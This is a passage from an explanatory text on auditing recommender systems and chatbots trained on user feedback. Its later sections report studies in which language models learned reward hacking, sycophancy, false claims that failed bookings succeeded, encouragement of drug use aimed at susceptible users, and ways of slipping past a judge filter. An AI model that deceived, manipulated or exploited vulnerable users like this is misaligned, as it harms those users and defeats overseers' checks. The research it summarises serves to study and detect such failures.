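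The researchers couldn't see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the copies with the system on. This biases the comparison in favour of those copies, because it measures them against their own average. Still, ads that would otherwise have gone to quite different audiences reached similar ones, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit ad.

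Even for housing, meeting the target had drawbacks. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less than before. The variance can fall because the favoured group loses access, even if the other group gains none.

The target also counts views instead of people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal numbers of male and female views. And because the target gives every ad equal weight, Meta could meet it while exempting the largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% of ads received 79% of views. The researchers do not claim that Meta exempts large campaigns, but the reviewer's check would not rule it out. They recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers.

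### The audit of Twitter's timeline

Ad audits show who receives an ad that the researchers made. To audit a social media feed, researchers need users' cooperation to find out what the system selects from everything available to them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for each user. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

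The users then rated all these tweets in random order, without having seen them on the site first. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards a political group. The newest tweets served as a baseline because they also reflect whom each user follows, so a user who follows angry accounts gets angry tweets in both sets.

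The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary within the baseline.

| What users rated | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
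| Wanting such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

One hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance was that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings that bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, so the hypothesis failed. The effects were in the same direction when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers.

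Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increases time spent on the site. Users therefore spent more time with the ranked feed even though they said they wanted its political tweets less. This is consistent with a learned signifier that works by upsetting people, but the audit does not identify one. The ranking at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, and the auditors could measure only its output, not what the system had learned about anger.

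Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's pool of roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility compared with Twitter's ranking, but hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

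The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also influenced the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. An experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, also from 2023, tested for lasting effects and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months.

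### The system changes during the test

Facebook's ad delivery reversed within an hour of a change in the ad's picture, and the Variance Reduction System took a few hours to start working on each ad. If a researcher runs one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, and Facebook retrains its model overnight, the ads may reach different audiences for reasons unrelated to their content. Running both ads at the same time solves this problem, but the result still applies only to the system as it was that day. The Twitter audit covers a ranking from February 2023, and later versions may be better or worse.

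Developers often publish a "model card", a short document that describes a model and its test results at release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a series of these cards is not enough for a system that keeps learning. The cards do not record why the designers chose an objective, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would change their minds. The paper proposes a Reward Report, which the designers update as the system and its effects change.

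For the news site in the earlier example, a Reward Report might state that the reward is clicks, on the assumption that a click shows interest. It might add that the editors will survey readers every month and reconsider the reward if more than 0.5 readers per 100 views feel misled. An auditor could then ask for the surveys and check whether the editors followed this plan. A Reward Report also has to cover changes made by people, such as choosing among several recommenders by how well each retains users over the long term.

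In their earlier policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommended that such reports become part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, open to audit by third parties and to challenge in court. But the company writes the reports, so they record what the designers believe the system is optimising, and the designers may not know that it has found a misleading headline. The reports are most useful alongside data that can contradict them.

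### Each user gets a different system

A personalised system can work well for most people and harm a few. If it shows harmful content to one user in a thousand, a random sample of 806 users, the size of the Twitter audit, has a 45% chance of including none of those users (0.999⁸⁰⁶ ≈ 0.45). Volunteers are also not a random sample, and the people worst affected may be less likely to install a research extension.

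Researchers can create test accounts that imitate a certain kind of user, but these accounts lack a real user's years of history. A better method is an experiment in which the platform randomly assigns real users to different rankings and outside researchers analyse the results. The platform can include enough people to study small groups and can follow them for months. But the company must agree to the experiment, and may agree only to those it expects to do well in.

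### Averages from a bandit are too low

An auditor with a bandit algorithm's complete click record may still draw the wrong conclusions. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that when an algorithm favours arms that have done well so far, each arm's observed average reward tends to fall below its true value.

The smallest case has three views and two headlines, each with a true click rate of 50%. The algorithm shows each headline once, then gives the third view to the one that did better, or to headline 1 if they tie. The first two views have four possible outcomes, all equally likely.

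| Headline 1, first view | Headline 2, first view | Third view goes to | Expected average, headline 1 | Expected average, headline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Click | Headline 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Click | No click | Headline 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| No click | Click | Headline 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| No click | No click | Headline 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both averages should be 0.5. When headline 1 starts with a click, it gets another view, which tends to pull its average down from 1 towards 0.5. When it starts without a click and headline 2 gets one, headline 1 isn't shown again, so its average stays at 0. Lucky starts get corrected more often than unlucky ones, so the averages are too low overall.

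Nie and colleagues show that this downward bias occurs under ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common algorithm with a confidence bonus. The bias is small for an arm with thousands of views and may nearly vanish for the best arm, but it matters more for arms that the algorithm stopped showing early. A contextual bandit divides its views among many kinds of user, so many combinations of arm and user have little data. If a headline can mislead only the people who click on it, an unlucky start would also make the record understate how many readers the headline misleads.

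*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains how to remove the bias if the algorithm makes some of its choices at random and the auditor knows the probabilities. Suppose the third view goes to the better-looking headline 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. The plain averages are still too low, at 0.45. The auditor can instead divide each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it. A click on a headline that had a 10% chance of appearing then counts as 10 clicks, which makes up for the nine times out of ten when it does not appear. Averaged over all possible histories, the estimate for headline 1 is exactly 0.5.

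Any single estimate can still be far off. If headline 1 gets no click at first, then appears despite a low probability and gets one, its estimated click rate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, or 500%. The estimates become less extreme with more data, but very large errors can remain more common than the usual formulas for confidence intervals assume. Hadad and colleagues therefore give less weight to rounds in which the arm was unlikely to appear, which makes the intervals valid again in large samples. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides intervals for contextual bandits, as long as the algorithm never completely stops exploring.

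### Logs of what the system tried

These corrections all require the probability of each choice, which an outsider cannot work out from what appears on the screen. A useful log would record, for every view, the information the system had about the user, the options available, the option it selected and the probability of that selection, the version of the policy running, and the user's response. With such a log, an auditor can also estimate what a different policy would have done, much as Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on Yahoo's records.

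A log is not enough if the policy chooses without any randomness. LinUCB, for example, gives the arm it chooses a probability of 1 and every other arm a probability of 0. No weighting can recover what would have happened with an arm that never appeared. The company would have to make a small share of choices at random and accept some lost clicks.

Outsiders also need records of the experiments that led to the current product. Users see only the winning headline, but Upworthy's archive includes the losing ones, which Robertson and colleagues needed to measure readers' preference for negative words. A full experiment record would also include the guardrail metrics and the reason for the final decision, so an auditor could see whether the company noticed a harm and launched the change anyway.

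Detailed logs put privacy at risk, since a viewing history can reveal someone's religion or health. To protect privacy, Meta adds noise to some figures it gives its reviewer. Imana and colleagues say this makes the figures less accurate and harder to verify. Auditors could work on a company's own computers and take away only results, but they would then depend on the company for access.

### Features without names

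The logs record what a system did without explaining what it responded to. Inside a modern recommender, a user's history becomes a list of numbers, and each number usually mixes several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable thing. If x is the original list, h the longer one and x̂ the attempt to rebuild x from h, training minimises

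‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises large or numerous entries in h, so the network learns to use few of them at a time.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to small recommenders trained on public records of film ratings and music listening. In the film model, the method turned 64 numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. The recommender was trained only on which films people rated, not on their genres, yet one feature had a correlation of 0.71 with horror films. Correlations were lower for broad categories such as crime (0.29). The best feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original numbers.

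Other features matched things outside the list of genres, such as Japanese animation, films from the 1980s and films in languages other than English. The last of these would interest an auditor looking for proxies, because it could stand in for ethnicity. The researchers could also change a feature and observe the effect. When they turned the science-fiction feature up very high for one user, every recommendation became science fiction. An auditor could instead switch off a suspected proxy and check whether different groups still receive different pictures. A company's own reviewers could run the same test before launch.

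Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, found similarly recognisable features in another common type of recommender, but warned that some designs tolerate the method better than others. The models in these studies are much smaller than a commercial feed, and the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders rarely have. It can also name only features that match a label someone has collected. When auditors already suspect a particular feature, a detector trained on labelled examples is more suitable. In the film study, such detectors reached an average correlation of 0.7. Sparse autoencoders are useful for finding candidate features nobody suspected, though someone still has to recognise them.

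### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives regulators and some researchers legal rights to information held by online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems, and pay for an independent audit. They must also take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. Regulators can demand data and require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data to study systemic risks.

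The Commission's detailed rules on researchers' access under the Act, which took effect in October 2025, list results of A/B tests of new features among their examples of data that researchers may request, though the Act's own articles do not mention A/B tests by name. No particular researcher is guaranteed to get these results, because the regulator decides on each request and a company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Researchers also have to know what to ask for. If they request the results of a bandit and receive only each arm's average, they will have the biased figures described above.

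### The Commission's findings on TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender in a press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. Unlike the Twitter auditors, the Commission's investigators were able to analyse the company's internal data and documents.

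In November 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings on how TikTok's "For You" feed can lead users into "rabbit holes". According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the Commission is concerned that users who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but in the Commission's view the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want less of. Someone with an eating disorder may watch a weight-loss video to the end even though they wish it had not appeared.

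The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would take away the most direct reward for content that people cannot stop watching. But the system could still find similar content through likes, comments or return visits, if these correlate with viewing time. That is a good reason to test regularly, since a single check after the change would miss whatever the system learned later. The Twitter audit gives some support for relying on stated preferences, but also suggests that users may then see less from people they disagree with.

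TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary. TikTok has the right to reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

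### Evidence from court cases

Lawsuits can also reveal internal experiments, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. One example is K.G.M. v. Meta and Google, a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube that a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026. Trial documents can show what a company's staff knew about a harm, which outside tests cannot. But they usually appear years after the experiments they describe, and each side's lawyers choose the ones that help its case.

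## 2023 to 2026: language models trained on users' reactions

An auditor who suspects a headline bandit can ask the company for every headline it could have shown, but a chatbot has no such list of replies. Its language model writes each reply one word or word fragment at a time, choosing from a set of likely continuations. If only ten continuations were plausible at each step, a twenty-word reply could take 10²⁰ forms. Nobody can approve the replies in advance because they do not exist until the model writes them. The search can try any cue that a sentence can carry, from a compliment to a false claim.

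Developers commonly train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores each reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare replies, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Some companies now use the reactions of ordinary users instead, which are free and plentiful.

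A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N replies to the same message, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a plea not to leave, and such a reply always scores highest. With four candidates, at least one contains the plea 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the time. If the developers then train the model to imitate the highest-scoring replies, about 18.5% of its replies will contain the plea before the next round of selection. A second round raises the share to 56% and a third to 96%. Real training is slower, because no feature always scores highest and developers usually penalise large departures from the original model, but the process can still start from an occasional accidental example.

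### Chai's chatbots

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to make these chatbots more engaging. For the chatbots themselves, the company started with GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

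The company's real target was retention, the share of new users who were still active 30 days later. Measuring it took a month per experiment, so the researchers looked for quicker signals in the conversation logs. One label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Other labels used requests for a different reply and the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies. The researchers trained the reward model to predict such labels, then used it to choose among several candidate replies (four in the early experiments).

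In live tests, this selection lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and increased retention by more than 30%. Training the reward model on more data made conversations longer. With 24 million examples, the increase was about 50%, and the gains had not levelled off.

Irvine and colleagues reason that people will talk for longer to a chatbot they find captivating. However, their simplest label counts a reply as a success whenever the user writes back, even if the user is only correcting a mistake or feels guilty about leaving. It also marks the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if that reply is a friendly goodnight to a user who needs to sleep. A reward based on this label favours replies that make it harder to stop. The published gains in conversation length and retention do not show whether Chai's chatbots learned to write such replies.

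### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta published a more detailed account two years later, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which they do on about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a language model to earn more of these hearts.

They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These correlations do not show that a chatbot which draws more hearts will keep more users.

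The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies, selected so that 10% had hearts. The model uses up to ten earlier turns of the conversation to estimate the chance that the latest reply will receive a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scores the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live tests.

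P[Love] also had weaknesses that its makers recognised. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, and filtering these cases out of the training data barely helped. It was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They started with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's own language model. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight they gave to hearts.

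| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts are so rare that the moderate version gained only about 97 extra hearts per million replies, and the aggressive version about 280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's percentage gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, so its true gain may be very small. The interval for the aggressive version is 19% to 37%.

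Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a chatbot's warmth may affect people most.

### How "bye" spread

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Presumably the user had got what they came for, which led to both the goodbye and the heart. Saying goodbye sooner does not make users more satisfied, but P[Love] predicts hearts from the text alone, so even a farewell that makes no sense can raise the score.

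In one of the researchers' examples, a user has just greeted the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another conversation, someone repeatedly typed gibberish to the aggressive version, which kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Chai's simplest label would instead have discouraged farewells, because it counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure and a farewell usually comes last. Neither this label, which favours prolonging conversations, nor the other company's reward, which favours ending them, depends on whether the user has anything more to ask.

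"Bye" is the clearest documented case of a learned signifier. Nobody had asked for it, but it became more common as Han and colleagues gave hearts more weight. They traced it to a pattern in users' behaviour and measured it in a live product. They describe the repeated goodbyes as reward hacking, and saw them only in the aggressive version. The harm is mild in most conversations, though an abrupt goodbye could hurt someone who came for support.

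A rough calculation suggests that "bye" explains little of the gain in hearts. If replies containing it earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, while the aggressive version gained 28%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, which no one has broken down into particular cues.

The researchers found the change in tone by reading samples and running a program that classifies sentiment. They acknowledge that this approach does not scale and misses finer changes. "Bye" was easy to find because a word search can count it, but a habit of telling people they are right would be harder to count because it has no fixed wording. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of excessive agreement of this kind.

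### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues measured losses in both helpfulness and safety, although their introduction says the model gained hearts while maintaining both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Under the standard formula for a reward model of this type, annotators would prefer one reply to another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline and the aggressive version 0.25 below, so annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively.

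On a set of safety prompts, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.9% to 13.8% and 14.6%, respectively. These changes are small, but they fit the bias in P[Love] against refusals.

The researchers' method added the objectives together, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness. They suggest instead giving a reply credit for likely hearts only if its helpfulness score is high. For the user who types gibberish, a goodbye might have a 0.6% chance of a heart and a helpfulness score of 0.3, while a request to rephrase might have a 0.1% chance and a score of 1.4 (these numbers are invented). If the minimum helpfulness score were 1, the goodbye would get no credit for hearts and the request would be preferred. If the user had said they were going to bed,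 the goodbye might score 1.5 for helpfulness and so get the credit.

This rule would apply to each reply separately, like a cap on each headline rather than on the average. The researchers left it for future work. It would block only cues that lower the helpfulness model's score, so flattery that paid annotators also enjoy would still get through.

They also propose using P[Love], alongside other checks, to stop the release of any version that users would like less. Choosing by P[Love] alone would have meant picking the aggressive version, even though it was the only one with visible reward hacking. Its average score was 0.0293, compared with 0.0260 for the moderate version and 0.0221 for the baseline.

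Meta has used a similar method for advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, presents AdLlama, a language model that writes text for adverts. The team trained a reward model, used it to train AdLlama by reinforcement learning, and ran A/B tests. As with headline C in the earlier example, a click on an advert shows that the text attracted someone, but not that the product was as described.

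### Models that single out susceptible users

Companies' live tests measure how real people react to replies but seldom measure whether the replies harmed anyone. Laboratory studies can test for harm directly, but they use software in place of real people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users. The model had already had safety training and gave almost entirely unproblematic replies at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky activities. The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

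- a user of a therapy chatbot describes a problem, such as an urge to gamble or drink;
- a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool fails;
- a user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking;
- a user asks a political question that reveals their own views.

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user in most settings and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

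Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged gambling and drug use when the user wanted approval. The booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded when it had failed, and they could not check because they did not see the error. The political chatbot agreed with extreme opinions. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

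In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is implausible for therapy. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, one that gave high ratings to replies endorsing a harmful wish and one that rewarded sensible advice. Background notes described users in the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the other 98% properly.

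Some invented ratings show why training can find such a small group.

| Policy | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so a system that could not tell users apart would give sensible advice. If the system can tell them apart, it gains 0.1 points by treating the two groups differently. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

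Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model had no later turns to plan for. It worked like a contextual bandit that generates its own options, with the user's notes as features. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps.

### A favourite colour as a proxy

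The word "gullible" makes the target obvious, so the researchers tried other ways of marking the susceptible users. In one experiment, with equal numbers of susceptible and ordinary users, the two types differed only in their favourite colour, which the notes revealed through harmless details such as a susceptible user's lucky red armband or the blue stress ball an ordinary user kept at work. The model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it tries harmful replies less often.

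The researchers had created the link between red and susceptibility themselves. In a real product, a similar cue might be a turn of phrase or the time of night when someone writes. A reviewer searching the training data for words about vulnerability would miss such a cue, just as deleting an ethnicity field leaves in place the viewing history that can indicate ethnicity.

Another version removed all such cues by making the notes and opening messages identical for both types of user, so the model could learn about users only from how they responded. The model still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with ordinary users, because it often mistook one type for the other.

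### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

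The tests were weak detectors. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ, because the tests contain few prompts like those from the users the model had learned to exploit.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. Before each round of training, it read the conversations and removed harmful ones, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

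In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming false success. Instead, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking when the booking tool failed, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users rated this higher than an error message, and the judge often missed it, although its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. The new behaviour is arguably worse from an auditor's point of view, because a traveller will discover a false booking at the airport but may never learn that the tool had failed.

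The judge had a different weakness in the therapy and political tasks. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before each reply. When a user addicted to methamphetamine asked whether to take some to get through a week of work, the model supported the idea in its reasoning and wrote of validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the same user was described as open to other ways of coping, the model advised against it. This resembles the planning that Carroll, Chan and colleagues require for intent, which the headline bandit lacked. But the prompt pressed the model hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a language model reaches its answer. More often, the model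 wrote that its harmful advice was for the user's own good.

### Moloch's Bargain

Competition may push language models in the same direction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies pairs of messages that compete for an audience. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

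For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each explained their thoughts and chose one of the messages. One method trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience members' thoughts. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new sources for each task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

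Their abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. When the trained model's sales pitch competed with one from the original model, simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. Each customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise, and the figure measures how well a pitch takes customers from a rival.

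The increases in harm are relative to the rate before training, which was often low.

| Harm | Model and training | Before | After | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, majority's choice | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen, majority's choice | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
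| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches per thousand, and the 188.6% rise in disinformation to about 31 more posts per thousand.

Two of the abstract's pairings also combine results from different models or methods. The abstract reports a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the Llama model with that gain, which was trained on the majority's choice, had a 5.7% rise. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it came from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from the same trained model.

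Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. Among 1,024 sales pitches, the number flagged for misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27, and counts of that size commonly vary by about five in either direction. El and Zou repeated the flagging three times, which shows how consistent GPT-4o was but not how much a new set of pitches would differ. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the much larger rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49.

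The results also depend on how harm was defined. The disinformation check flagged any message containing a number that was missing from the source. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would miss a lie without numbers. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may use honestly.

The results also depended on the model and the audience. Llama's posts gained 2.4 points in engagement while disinformation in them fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Audience members in the main experiment had biographies, some based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' average gains were about as large as before or larger, although Qwen's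 gains on social media were smaller. With this audience, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, while average disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Training a model to win over an audience can increase deception even when the instructions forbid it, but does not do so reliably. The outcome depends on what the audience likes and on what the model would have written without that training.

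### What simulated audiences can show

To check the simulated audience against real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the Llama model trained with text feedback and the other from the original model. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

This suggests that training with a simulated audience can lead a model to write pitches that people prefer. The analysis overstates the statistical evidence because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though they came from only 38 people judging 49 products. In the extreme case where everyone agreed about each product, there would be only 49 independent results, and a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test also did not measure whether the pitches people preferred were the deceptive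 ones.

In other ways the simulations probably overstate the danger. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or warn anyone else. El and Zou note that real people can use outside knowledge and punish invented claims. In the booking experiments the tool always failed, and the simulated users who took up risky activities had good experiences, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

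Real users also give feedback much less often. Every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas Meta's users left a heart on one reply in a thousand. If 2% of those users were susceptible and left hearts as often as anyone else, about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data would have come from them, mixed with hearts given for good reasons. P[Love] also received only the conversation, without notes about the user, so it could detect a susceptible person only from their messages with the chatbot. A chatbot that remembers users across conversations would provide more clues.

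Other differences could make products more dangerous than the simulations. Most of the models had about eight billion parameters and were trained with fairly simple methods on short conversations. A large company can train a more capable model on years of reactions from millions of people, whose weaknesses vary far more than those of 20 invented characters.

A related experiment gives some idea of how much the results depend on the mix of users. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated therapy users, varying the share who were "biased" towards harmful choices. They then tested it on DeceptionBench, a set of situations that tempt a model to deceive and are unrelated to the training conversations. When the model was trained to imitate the highest-rated conversations, its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased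 users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20% and 36.5% when every user was biased.

The overall rise suggests that dishonesty learned from users' ratings can spread to other situations. But the increase was small when 10% of users were biased, and the rate fell again at 20%, so the result is not good evidence that having 10% biased users makes a model noticeably more deceptive. Another test measured whether a model states facts honestly under pressure. Scores on it fell when only 5% of users were biased, from 47.8 to 44.9 with one training method and from 48.0 to 41.4 with another. Hu and colleagues concede that simulated users cannot capture the variety of real ones, and say that truly biased people would be hard to recruit.

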